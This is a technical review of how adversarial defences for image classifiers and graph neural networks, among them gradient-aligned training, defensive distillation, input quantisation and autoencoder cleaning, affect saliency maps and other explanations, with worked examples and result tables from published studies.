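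Noack and colleagues included two controls. In one, they shuffled the pixels of each target, which preserves its values but destroys its pattern. In the other, they took the SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three random starts, under 40-step PGD attacks, which are weaker than AutoAttack.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack, 80/255 | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
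|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial (source of the robust maps) | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Maps from the ordinary network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Maps from the robust network, shuffled | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Maps from the robust network | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |

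Under the ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255, training with shuffled maps raised robust accuracy from 0.74% to 29.19%. The penalty on the gradient's size probably accounts for most of this gain. Using unshuffled maps added another 17 percentage points, so the content of the target also matters. On MNIST, robust accuracy fell steadily as Noack and colleagues shuffled more pixels, even though the gradients also became smaller, so gradient size alone cannot explain the decline.

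But the pattern helped only when it came from an adversarially trained network. Maps from the ordinary network worked no better than shuffled ones, even though SmoothGrad had removed some of their noise. The targets may therefore have carried information about which features the robust network relied on, whether or not people find those features meaningful.

Noack and colleagues argue that their method does more than copy the robust network, because SmoothGrad targets usually gave better results than that network's plain gradients. On MNIST, under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.25, their network also reached 41.22%, compared with 32.07% for the network that supplied the maps. However, the network that supplied the maps had trained against ℓ2 attacks, and another network trained against stronger ℓ2 attacks reached 49.98%.

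*What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) also uses input gradients to transfer robustness from one network to another. Such methods show that gradients contain information about robustness, but they cannot show that a network with good explanations becomes robust without adversarial training at some stage.

### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed both the robust source network and the size penalty. They minimised

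L(x) + λ Σₖ (1 − cos(∇z_k, t_k))

where t_k is a direction that should make the image look more like class k. The cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so the objective does not penalise its size, though training could still shorten it as a side effect.

Three kinds of target point from the current image towards an image that represents the class: an arbitrary training image, the average of the class, or the image most similar to the current one in a sample of the class. For the fourth kind, Ganz and colleagues used a diffusion model to compute the direction that makes the image more typical of class k. They then subtracted the direction that makes it more typical of images in general, to remove the part that all the classes share.

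The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
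| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four targets produced substantial robustness against ℓ2 attacks without training on attacked images. Diffusion targets did better than adversarial training in settings where adversarial training struggles. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the network reached 65.96% accuracy under the same ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.33% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 61.02%, compared with 42.99% for adversarial training. The method was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, at 25.21%, though the ordinary network reached only 2.37%.

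A two-dimensional example shows why such targets might help. Ganz and colleagues alternated two classes of data along a straight line. An ordinary network separated the classes perfectly, but parts of its decision boundary ran close to the data, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Training with nearest-image targets made the gradients point along the line. The boundary then crossed the line at closer to a right angle and lay farther from the data, and the network kept 75.5% accuracy under attack. This is the off-manifold robustness that Srinivas and colleagues describe.

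These experiments come much closer to isolating the effect of the gradient's direction, but they may not isolate the effect of the explanation's quality. A gradient that points towards one arbitrary photograph of a cat is a crude explanation of why an image is or isn't a cat, yet this target gave more robustness than the nearest image did. A smooth direction that stays consistent across a class may be enough for robustness. The diffusion targets also came from a model trained on noisy images, so they may smooth the classifier in a way that improves robustness regardless of how its gradients look. Shuffling the targets, as Noack and colleagues did, would help to separate these effects.

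Ganz and colleagues found that a larger λ made the network more robust. When they followed the gradients towards another class, it also gave images that looked more convincing to them by eye. Adding their objective to TRADES raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.54% to 45.78% under the ℓ∞ attack, but that result includes adversarial training.

### Edges as the target

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an even simpler target on ImageNet. They trained a Swin transformer to align its logit gradients with a map of the image's edges, without attacked images, a robust source network or a size penalty. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 rose from 0% to 35.02%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. Accuracy on unaltered images was 76.80%.

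Two variants failed. Training to align the gradient of the loss with the edges never converged. Training to align the saliency map, which contains absolute values, did converge, but the network was not robust. Its gradient had the right size at each pixel, but the sign flipped rapidly. The map would still look well aligned when drawn in the usual way, so a map that resembles the object does not by itself make a network robust.

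Even in the successful version, the network could match the edge map without relying on edges for its decisions. The map is the same for every class, so the network could add one edge-detecting function to all its logits, which would leave every probability unchanged. The correlations with edges suggest that something like this may have happened in part. In the edge-trained network, the correlation was +0.61 for the logit's saliency map but +0.39 for the loss gradient, in which shared terms cancel. In the adversarially trained network, the two correlations were almost equal. The edge-trained network is robust, but its saliency map probably overstates how much its decisions depend on edges.

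### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Two methods from 2026 combine explanation targets with adversarial training, so their headline results cannot show what the explanations contribute. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, minimise a sum of four terms:

L_cls + 0.5 L_adv + L_egl + L_reg

L_cls is the ordinary classification loss. L_adv penalises differences in predicted probabilities and Grad-CAM heatmaps between an image and its PGD-attacked copy. L_egl, the explanation guidance, compares the heatmap with a greyscale copy of the image. L_reg trains on blends of two images from the same class and favours concise heatmaps.

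Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight image collections, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. They attacked the networks with ten-step PGD and a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. The full method had the highest robust accuracy on all eight collections, but the six other defences in the comparison did not include standard PGD training.

Their ablation is more informative because it removes the explanation guidance but keeps the adversarial term. The table also gives comprehensiveness, which is how many percentage points the probability falls when the highlighted region is removed. The fall should be larger for a more faithful map.

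| Image collection | Robust accuracy, full method | Robust accuracy, no guidance | Comprehensiveness, full method | Comprehensiveness, no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 98.23% | 97.34% | 9.65 | 3.40 |
| LabelMe | 55.66% | 55.66% | 19.71 | 26.28 |
| SUN09 | 52.19% | 55.23% | 16.40 | 23.49 |
| VOC2007 | 45.18% | 47.59% | 25.70 | 24.81 |
| Location 38 | 54.52% | 54.33% | 62.75 | 63.49 |
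| Location 43 | 48.34% | 49.60% | 57.02 | 60.45 |
| Location 46 | 42.40% | 42.82% | 58.44 | 37.73 |
| Location 100 | 55.27% | 62.40% | 86.47 | 59.66 |

Removing the guidance raised robust accuracy on five collections, left it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on two. Removing the adversarial term lowered it far more, for example from 52.19% to 7.42% on SUN09. So the adversarial term seems to produce most of the robustness, although the variant without guidance still penalises changes in the heatmap under attack.

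Chen and colleagues accept that the guidance can reduce robustness somewhat but say that it significantly improves interpretability. Their figures support the interpretability claim only in part. Comprehensiveness rose on four datasets and fell on the other four, while sufficiency, the companion measure that tests the highlighted region alone, got worse on six. The greyscale target may be the cause, because it treats bright pixels as important. For a photograph of a dark animal on snow, it would direct the heatmap to the snow.

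### LIME-guided refinement

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to find features that a network should not depend on. They call a feature spurious if it has a high LIME score that a reference network does not support, a large gradient or a score that varies greatly when the input changes. They mask these features and retrain the network with the objective

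L_task + α L_adv + λ L_reg

where L_adv is the loss on single-step attacks and L_reg is the average squared gradient at the spurious features. The method therefore contains both adversarial training and an open gradient penalty. After retraining, they recompute the LIME scores and repeat the process.

A ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.01 rose from 44.06% to 71.41% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.06% to 41.96% on CIFAR-100. That budget is less than a third of the usual 8/255, and the paper does not give the number of PGD steps. Under a single-step attack with a budget of 0.03, close to the usual size, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 21.95% to 50.05%. The baseline network had not gone through the refinement. Without results for adversarial training alone, we can't tell whether LIME contributed to these gains.

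Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Under the single-step attack with a budget of 0.01, the refined network scored 72.59% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but 90.69% on images with added Gaussian noise. Adding noise should not make attacked images that much easier to classify, so the two experiments probably used different networks or settings.

Wang and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a prediction. The bound resembles the ratio of logit gap to gradient norm, but they set the gradients of the spurious features to zero on the grounds that training has made them small. An ℓ∞ attacker can still use these features, because many small gradients add up. The averaging classifier in the toy problem has a hundred tiny weights. Treating them as zero would make the classifier appear immune to attack, although an ℓ∞ attack defeats it almost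 completely.

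## Defensive distillation and input quantisation

A network can have tiny input gradients without being robust. Multiplying the cat network's weights and constant by 100 flattened its loss but changed none of its decisions. Defensive distillation has much the same effect through training, and input quantisation makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Either defence can weaken or erase an explanation without making the network much harder to fool.

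Defensive distillation and input quantisation are examples of gradient masking, a term that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients. An attacker who can estimate the missing gradient, or use one from another network, can still change the prediction. The lack of useful gradients also makes it difficult to explain the network's predictions with gradient-based methods.

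### Training on softened probabilities

Engineers first used distillation to compress networks, by training a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, made both networks the same size and aimed for robustness instead. Their softmax divides every logit by a temperature T:

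p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_C / T))

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If two classes have logits of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.982 at T = 1 and 0.550 at T = 20. The method has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the correct labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on every training image, still at that temperature, and record its probabilities.
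3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at that temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than the labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which tells the second network that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected this to discourage overconfidence and make the network respond more smoothly to its input. They also derived how a class probability depends on a pixel:

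∂p_i/∂x_j = (p_i / T) × Σ_l p_l (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

Papernot and colleagues concluded that, if the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature T makes this derivative smaller. That is true when the logits are close together but not when they are far apart. With two classes and logits of 20 and 0, the derivative of the first class's probability with respect to its logit is about 0.000000002 at T = 1 and about 0.01 at T = 20. They also supposed that the network would keep its low sensitivity after T returned to 1, because the weights do not change then, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

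In the first tests of defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues attacked the networks with JSMA, altering up to 112 features. At a temperature of 100, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature they tried.

Distillation made the network's gradients almost vanish. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. The calculations used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so many of these gradients had probably rounded to zero.

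### Larger logits and the same decisions

The second network has to match the recorded probabilities after the softmax divides its logits by T, so it learns logits about T times larger. At test time, the softmax no longer divides them by T. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the average ℓ1 norm of the logits rose from 5.8 without distillation to 482 at a temperature of 100.

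An idealised case with two classes shows how this affects an explanation. Let m be the margin of an ordinary network, the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other. Suppose that distillation at T = 20 produces a network whose margin is exactly 20m. The predicted class then has probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) in the ordinary network and 1 / (1 + e⁻²⁰ᵐ) in the distilled one. The table compares the two networks on an image with m = 1.

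| Quantity | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 20 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.731 | 0.999999998 |
| Derivative of the margin with respect to m | 1 | 20 |
| Derivative of the probability with respect to m | 0.197 | 0.00000004 |

Since m and 20m have the same sign, the two networks make the same decision on every input, and any input that fools one also fools the other. A pixel affects the probability only through m, so distillation multiplies every entry of the probability map by the same factor. The two networks' maps are therefore identical once each is scaled to full brightness.

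On a common scale, the distilled network's probability map is almost black, as if no pixel mattered, while its margin map is 20 times brighter, as if the network had become far more sensitive. Neither map's brightness indicates how robust the network is. If the probability gradients round to zero, rescaling cannot recover the map. Dividing the logits by T before computing the map avoids both problems.

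Distillation increases the integrated gradients of the probability, although it shrinks the vanilla gradient. Before distillation, the probability of cat rises from 0.289 for a black baseline to 0.574 for the cat image, so the attributions sum to 0.285. If distillation multiplies the cat logit by 20, the probability rises from almost 0 for the baseline to 0.998 for the image, and the attributions sum to about 0.998. The first pixel's entry in the vanilla gradient of the probability falls from 0.489 to 0.099.

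With more than two classes, even the normalised probability map can change. Suppose the logits for kingfisher, sparrow and heron are 2, 1 and 0. In Papernot and colleagues' formula, the gradient of the kingfisher probability combines the contrast with the sparrow (a 73% share) and the contrast with the heron (27%). If all three logits are 20 times larger, the sparrow's share is practically 100%. The map then shows almost only what separates a kingfisher from a sparrow, although the scaling doesn't change how the network ranks the classes for any image.

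The larger logits also affect faithfulness tests that use probabilities. In the earlier example with a beak, wing and tail, multiplying the logits by 20 would worsen the deletion score of a perfect map from 0.746 to 0.875 and improve its insertion score from 0.833 to 0.875. LIME and SHAP have a related problem when they explain probabilities, because hiding part of the bird barely changes the output until the remaining parts no longer favour "kingfisher".

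In practice, a distilled network may not learn exactly the same function as an ordinary one. But in the ROAR comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the two networks' gradient maps scored about the same, as expected if distillation mainly rescaled the logits. ROAR ranks pixels, so a uniform change in a map's brightness does not affect its score.

### Stronger attacks on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner also used their explanation for the failed attacks to repair one of them, JSMA. Distillation makes JSMA's gradients vanish when it uses the probabilities, and when it uses the logits, it treats changes in all of them as equally important. Raising an unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, but the attack may reject a useful pixel because of that change. An explanation of raw logits can mislead a reader in the same way, by marking pixels that change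 a logit without affecting the prediction.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax, which restored usable gradients, and slightly changed how the attack chooses pixels. The attack then reached its target class for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

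Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced new attacks for three ways of measuring the size of a change. All three attacks succeeded on every image, with and without distillation, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the attacker aimed for a random class, the average ℓ2 change was 1.76 for an ordinary MNIST network and 2.2 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.33 and 0.60. Distillation therefore increased the change needed, but by far less than the original results had suggested.

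Varying the temperature gave clearer evidence of masking. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose from 1 to 100, but the size of the change that the new ℓ2 attack needed on MNIST was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Nearly all altered images that fooled an ordinary network with high enough confidence also fooled the distilled one, so the attacker didn't need the distilled network's gradients.

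Dividing the logits by T removes the rounding problem, but for reasons that remain unexplained, it did not make the fast gradient sign method effective again. Stopping one weak attack does not make a defence robust, and *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that other attacks simpler and older than Carlini and Wagner's also get past distillation.

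### Rounding the input

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed using fewer, on the hypothesis that the finest levels carry little that a classifier needs but give an attacker room to work. With 3 bits there are 8 levels, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the quantiser computes

q(x) = round(7x) / 7

Rounding to the nearest seventh turns a pixel value of 0.52 into 4/7, or 0.571. Lowering the pixel by 0.01 doesn't change the output, because 0.51 also rounds to 4/7. Lowering it by 0.05 gives 0.47, which rounds to 3/7, or 0.429. The output jumps at 0.5 and at about 0.643 but is constant between them, so its derivative at 0.52 is zero.

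Suppose a network's score is 3 times the quantised value of this one pixel. The vanilla gradient is zero, although the pixel alone determines the score. Integrated gradients also fail, because the score rises from 0 at a black baseline to 1.714 at 0.52 only in jumps, and numerically averaging the slopes along the path gives zero. The attributions therefore don't sum to the change in the score, since completeness requires a function without jumps.

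Explainers that make large changes to the input still work. Occlusion marks the pixel as important because replacing it with black lowers the score by 1.714. LIME and SHAP would also detect its importance if their changes crossed a quantiser threshold. SmoothGrad would not, because it averages the gradients of noisy copies, and each of those gradients is zero. Averaging the outputs of noisy copies would help, because with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average score changes by about 3 per unit of pixel value, as it would without the quantiser.

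Two common methods recover a gradient map. The first treats the quantised image as the input and explains only the network after the quantiser. The second, the straight-through gradient, applies the quantiser normally when computing the score but sets its slope to 1 when computing the gradient.

| Explanation of the pixel | Exact derivative | Network after the quantiser | Straight-through gradient |
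|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0 | 1.714 | 1.56 |

Explaining the network after the quantiser and using a straight-through gradient always give the same vanilla gradient, since both evaluate the network's gradient at the quantised image. They differ for integrated gradients. Explaining the network after the quantiser uses the distance from 0 to the quantised value, 0.571, and preserves completeness. The straight-through version uses the distance from 0 to the original value, 0.52, and does not preserve completeness.

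A recovered gradient describes the trend in the defended system's score but not the effect of small input changes. With a slope of 3, lowering the pixel by 0.01 should reduce the score by 0.03, and lowering it by 0.05 should reduce it by 0.15. The actual reductions are 0 and 0.43. If the defender added the quantiser without retraining the network, the recovered map is also just the original network's map for an image with fewer colours, so any difference in the map should not be attributed to a change in how the network makes its decision.

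### What rounding does to an attack

Quantisation erases some small perturbations and enlarges others. If a pixel value falls from 0.501 to 0.499, its rounded value falls from 0.571 to 0.429. Suppose an attacker can change each value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.01, and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 7% of the values, or 10,500, are close enough to a rounding threshold to cross it in the direction the attacker wants. Each of these changes by 0.143 after rounding, so the average change across the image is still 0.01. With a linear score, the attack would do about as much damage as it would without quantisation.

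The same arithmetic limits how stable the recovered maps are. If no pixel crosses a threshold, the quantised image and its map stay the same. In a large photograph, however, even faint noise pushes thousands of pixels across a threshold.

Rounding gives more protection when few pixels lie near a threshold. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are almost black or almost white, so with 1-bit colour an attacker has to change them a lot to alter their rounded values. This gives a real but limited gain in robustness. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports an attack on this defence that succeeded on every image tested but needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.86, compared with 1.38 without the defence.

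On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues attacked five input transformations, including bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. They bypassed both of these with the straight-through gradient, the same substitute that recovers an explanation. For the strongest of the five, accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget the original defenders considered. Athalye and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy for bit-depth reduction.

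Athalye and colleagues also tested thermometer encoding, which represents a pixel by a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for a brighter pixel. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.031. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with ramps to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 0%. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had appeared to give 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% of adversarial training alone. The encoding had masked the gradients, which weakened the attack used in training and made the training less effective.

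Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially. Ordinary PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, which is one reason to take changes in the maps of adversarially trained networks more seriously.

Results against attackers who cannot access the network's gradients are mixed. *TREND* (2020) found that rounding the input to a few bits significantly reduces the success of attacks transferred from another network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested feature distillation, a defence based on JPEG compression and unrelated to defensive distillation, against an attacker who could query the defended network and train a substitute on its outputs. On Fashion-MNIST, the defence did worse than no defence. On CIFAR-10, it did about the same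 or worse, except against the strongest version of the attack, where it improved accuracy by 13.8%.

Certain results can warn an evaluator that a defence masks gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- Single-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail.
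- Random search finds successful perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

Gradients can be unsound even when none of these signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. A changed map together with high accuracy under PGD is therefore weak evidence that a network's decisions rest on a different basis. The network should also remain accurate under an attack designed for its defence.

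### Cleaning the image with an autoencoder

Autoencoder cleaning passes the image through a network that compresses and reconstructs it, in the hope that the reconstruction keeps the object and loses the perturbation. Unlike rounding, this usually leaves a gradient that is not zero. If A is the autoencoder and f the classifier, the chain rule gives

∇ₓ f(A(x)) = J_A(x)ᵀ ∇f(A(x))

where J_A is the table of derivatives of each reconstructed pixel with respect to each original pixel. The map therefore combines what the classifier uses with how the autoencoder spreads each original pixel over the reconstruction.

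A simple blur can stand in for the autoencoder. Suppose it pairs the first two pixels of the cat image and the last two, and replaces each pixel with three quarters of its own value plus a quarter of its partner's. The classifier's weights are still (2, −1, 0.5, 0.5), but the gradient with respect to the original image is (1.25, −0.25, 0.5, 0.5). The blur moves the second pixel from second most important to least important.

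For this image, the defence makes the map smoother but the prediction easier to flip. Blurring also lowers the gradient's ℓ1 norm from 4 to 2.5, which on its own would make the prediction more robust, but it halves the cat logit from 0.3 to 0.15. An ℓ∞ change of just over 0.06 is now enough to flip the prediction, compared with 0.075 before.

Real autoencoders have often failed against attackers who take them into account. Papernot and colleagues noted that an early denoising autoencoder removed much of the adversarial noise, but that attackers could evade the autoencoder and classifier together. PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to move an input towards more typical images, appeared to give 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by computing gradients as if the cleaning step returned its input unchanged. A similar defence, Defense-GAN, did better on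 MNIST, where their attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

### Direct measurements of explanations

Few studies have measured how these defences change explanations. For defensive distillation, the main evidence on images is Zeng and colleagues' comparison. For graph networks, *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks* (Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues, 2025) reports how defences affect interpretability. There seems to be no published comparison of saliency maps before and after reducing the images' bit depth.

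In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues studied autoencoder cleaning by comparing neurons instead of pixels. Their network detected breast cancer in tissue images. They put an autoencoder either in front of the whole network or between its convolutional layers and its final, fully connected layers. For attacked images that fooled the undefended network, they counted the neurons in those final layers that took part in each prediction.

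In one example, the autoencoder at the front reduced the number of active neurons in the first of these layers from 81 to 36 and raised the number in the next layer from 41 to 58. The autoencoder in the middle raised the first count to 91 and reduced the second to 25. Across all the attacked images, the front autoencoder almost always reduced the first count and raised the second. The middle one usually raised the first count but had no consistent effect on the second.

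The final layers had the same weights with and without the autoencoders, so the changes came entirely from those layers' inputs. But the comparison does not separate changes in explanation from changes in prediction, because the network no longer misclassified many of the images once they were cleaned. The counts also do not measure which parts of the tissue mattered. The front autoencoder reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 85.1% to 70.0%, while the middle one reduced it only to 82.4%.

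There is more evidence on quantising the network itself, which engineers do to save memory and computation rather than to stop attacks. *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks* (2021) examined networks with binary values, which use substitute gradients much like the straight-through gradient. Their vanilla gradient maps looked like those of ordinary networks, but their SmoothGrad maps were much less clear. With 50% noise, the SmoothGrad maps were almost random, whereas those of ordinary networks still showed a vague outline of the object. A normal-looking map from a substitute gradient therefore does not guarantee that other explainers will work normally.

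Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, rounded the weights of five trained image networks to 8 bits and compared explanations before and after. For DenseNet161, the average correlation was 0.987 between LIME maps and 0.977 between Grad-CAM maps. For EfficientNet-B0, the correlations were 0.228 and 0.670, although its accuracy remained competitive. The top 20% of pixels in EfficientNet-B0's two LIME maps had an overlap of 0.143 (shared area divided by total area covered), while two random selections would overlap by about 0.11. LIME's random sampling may explain some of this, but Grad-CAM does not sample, and its maps also changed most for EfficientNet-B0. These figures do not predict the effect of input quantisation, which changes the network's input but not the function it computes.

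## Explanation subgraphs of defended graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers, and edges between them, such as citations. Each node usually has features, such as the words in the paper. An attacker can make a graph neural network misclassify a node by altering features, much like altering pixels in an image, or by adding or deleting edges. A defence can therefore change which features or edges an explanation highlights, or both. Most measurements of these changes come from one research group, which reports large improvements for almost every defence, but many of those improvements are hard to interpret because of how the group scored explanations.

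### Message passing and graph explainers

Most graph networks use message passing. Each layer combines every node's representation with those of its neighbours and transforms the result. After two layers, a node's prediction depends only on nodes up to two steps away, so nothing farther away belongs in its explanation. A common design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), combines the representations in a weighted sum.

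Suppose a one-layer network adds a paper's own feature to the features of the papers it cites and uses the sum as the logit for "biology". The paper has a feature of 0 and cites papers A, B and C, whose features are 2, 1 and −1. The sum is 2, which gives a "biology" probability of 0.881. Deleting the citation of A lowers the sum to 0 and the probability to 0.5.

An edge is either present or absent, so there is no ordinary gradient with respect to it. GNNExplainer gets round this by multiplying each edge by a mask value between 0 and 1, and it can do the same for features. It uses gradient descent to minimise

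−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M)) + penalty(M)

Here y is the predicted class, A is the table of edges and M is a table of adjustable numbers. The sigmoid function σ maps these numbers to values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The penalty favours small masks with values close to 0 or 1. Finally, GNNExplainer drops the entries with low values.

In the example, every mask value is 0 or 1, and the penalty is 0.1 per edge. Keeping only the edge to A gives a prediction loss of 0.127 and a penalty of 0.1, for a total loss of 0.227. Keeping the edges to A and B gives a total of 0.249, so the explanation is the edge to A alone. Halving the logit makes the network less confident but changes none of its decisions. The total is then 0.413 for A alone and 0.401 for A and B, so the explanation grows to two edges. A defence that affects only a network's confidence can therefore change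 the size of its explanation subgraphs.

SubgraphX, a slower explainer, searches the connected subgraphs around a node instead of using a mask. It scores each subgraph by its Shapley value, which SHAP uses for single features. There are usually too many subgraphs to check, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore only the promising ones.

### Adversarial training on molecules and Bitcoin accounts

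In *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training*, Loveland, Hiszpanski and colleagues (2021) trained two-layer GCNs on single-step attacks. One version of the attack altered the node features. Another attacked the edges indirectly by altering the hidden representations, which summarise each node's neighbourhood.

One task was to distinguish 402 explosives from 2,524 pharmaceuticals by their molecular structure. Nobody knows the correct explanation for each molecule, so Loveland and colleagues compared each trained network's explanations with those of untrained networks with random weights. If the two agree, the explanation probably reflects the molecule's structure rather than what the network learned. They trained ten networks of each kind and compared each with 50 untrained ones.

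For vanilla gradients, the average correlation was 0.50 after ordinary training, 0.41 after training on attacked features, and 0.51 after training on attacked hidden representations. For Grad-CAM, the average was 0.47 in all three cases, although the paper describes both explainers as improved.

A lower correlation is not necessarily better, since random scores would also bring it close to zero. Loveland and colleagues therefore also showed a chemist explanations of 50 molecules in random order and asked which best matched chemical intuition. The chemist chose the vanilla gradients of the adversarially trained network 84.6% of the time. No whole number of choices out of 50 gives that percentage, so the chemist may have skipped some molecules (33 out of 39 would fit).

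The chemist noted that the preferred maps marked complete nitro groups, which are common in explosives, while the others marked scattered atoms. Loveland and colleagues call the ordinary network's maps sparse and the robust network's compact. Perceptual alignment seems to have improved here without the gain in sparsity that adversarial training produces on images. One chemist's judgement is limited evidence, but it suggests that the lower correlation was not just noise.

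The other task was to identify trustworthy accounts in a network of 3,783 Bitcoin users. Loveland and colleagues had reference explanations for this task and measured how precisely GNNExplainer recovered them for 50 accounts. Neither kind of adversarial training gave a clear gain on the test accounts. Loveland and colleagues suspect that, to improve explanations, training has to attack whatever the explainer highlights, which here was edges. This is plausible, but differences in task, data or measure between the two experiments could also explain the different results.

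Without adversarial training, accuracy was 99% on the molecules and 93% on the Bitcoin accounts, and adversarial training changed it by at most 2%. Loveland and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how robust the networks were.

### Seven defences on citation and purchase graphs

Lukyanov and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of seven defences. Five target evasion attacks: adversarial training, gradient regularisation, defensive distillation, input quantisation and autoencoder cleaning. The adversarial training used single-step attacks that changed features by at most 0.01. The other two defences target poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data. The Jaccard defence deletes edges between nodes that share few features, and GNNGuard gives less weight to messages along suspicious edges.

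The experiments used three citation graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed) and two graphs of products bought on Amazon (Photo and Computers). Nodes have about 3 to 5 neighbours on average in the citation graphs and more than 30 in the purchase graphs. Four of the six architectures were two-layer and three-layer versions of GCN and the similar SAGE. The other two were two-layer versions of GAT, which weights neighbours by attention, and GIN, which is especially sensitive to the shape of a neighbourhood. In each round, GNNExplainer was used to explain the predictions for ten random nodes.

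Lukyanov and colleagues scored the explanations in four ways:

- Sparsity is the share of mask entries that are not zero, so a lower score means a sparser explanation.
- Fidelity compares the network's output on the masked graph with its output on the full graph.
- Stability is the Euclidean distance between the masks before and after random changes to up to 5% of the features and the removal of up to 5% of the nodes. Lower is better.
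- Consistency is the cosine similarity between masks from repeated runs.

Consistency was at least 0.990 with and without a defence. The table shows Sparsity and Fidelity, with the range over the seven defences.

| Graphs and layers | Sparsity, undefended | Sparsity, defended | Fidelity, undefended | Fidelity, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, two layers | 0.347 | 0.007–0.020 | 0.846 | 0.994–0.999 |
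| Citation, three layers | 0.350 | 0.005–0.035 | 0.760 | 0.995 |
| Purchase, two layers | 0.798 | 0.306–0.361 | 0.796 | 0.883–0.908 |
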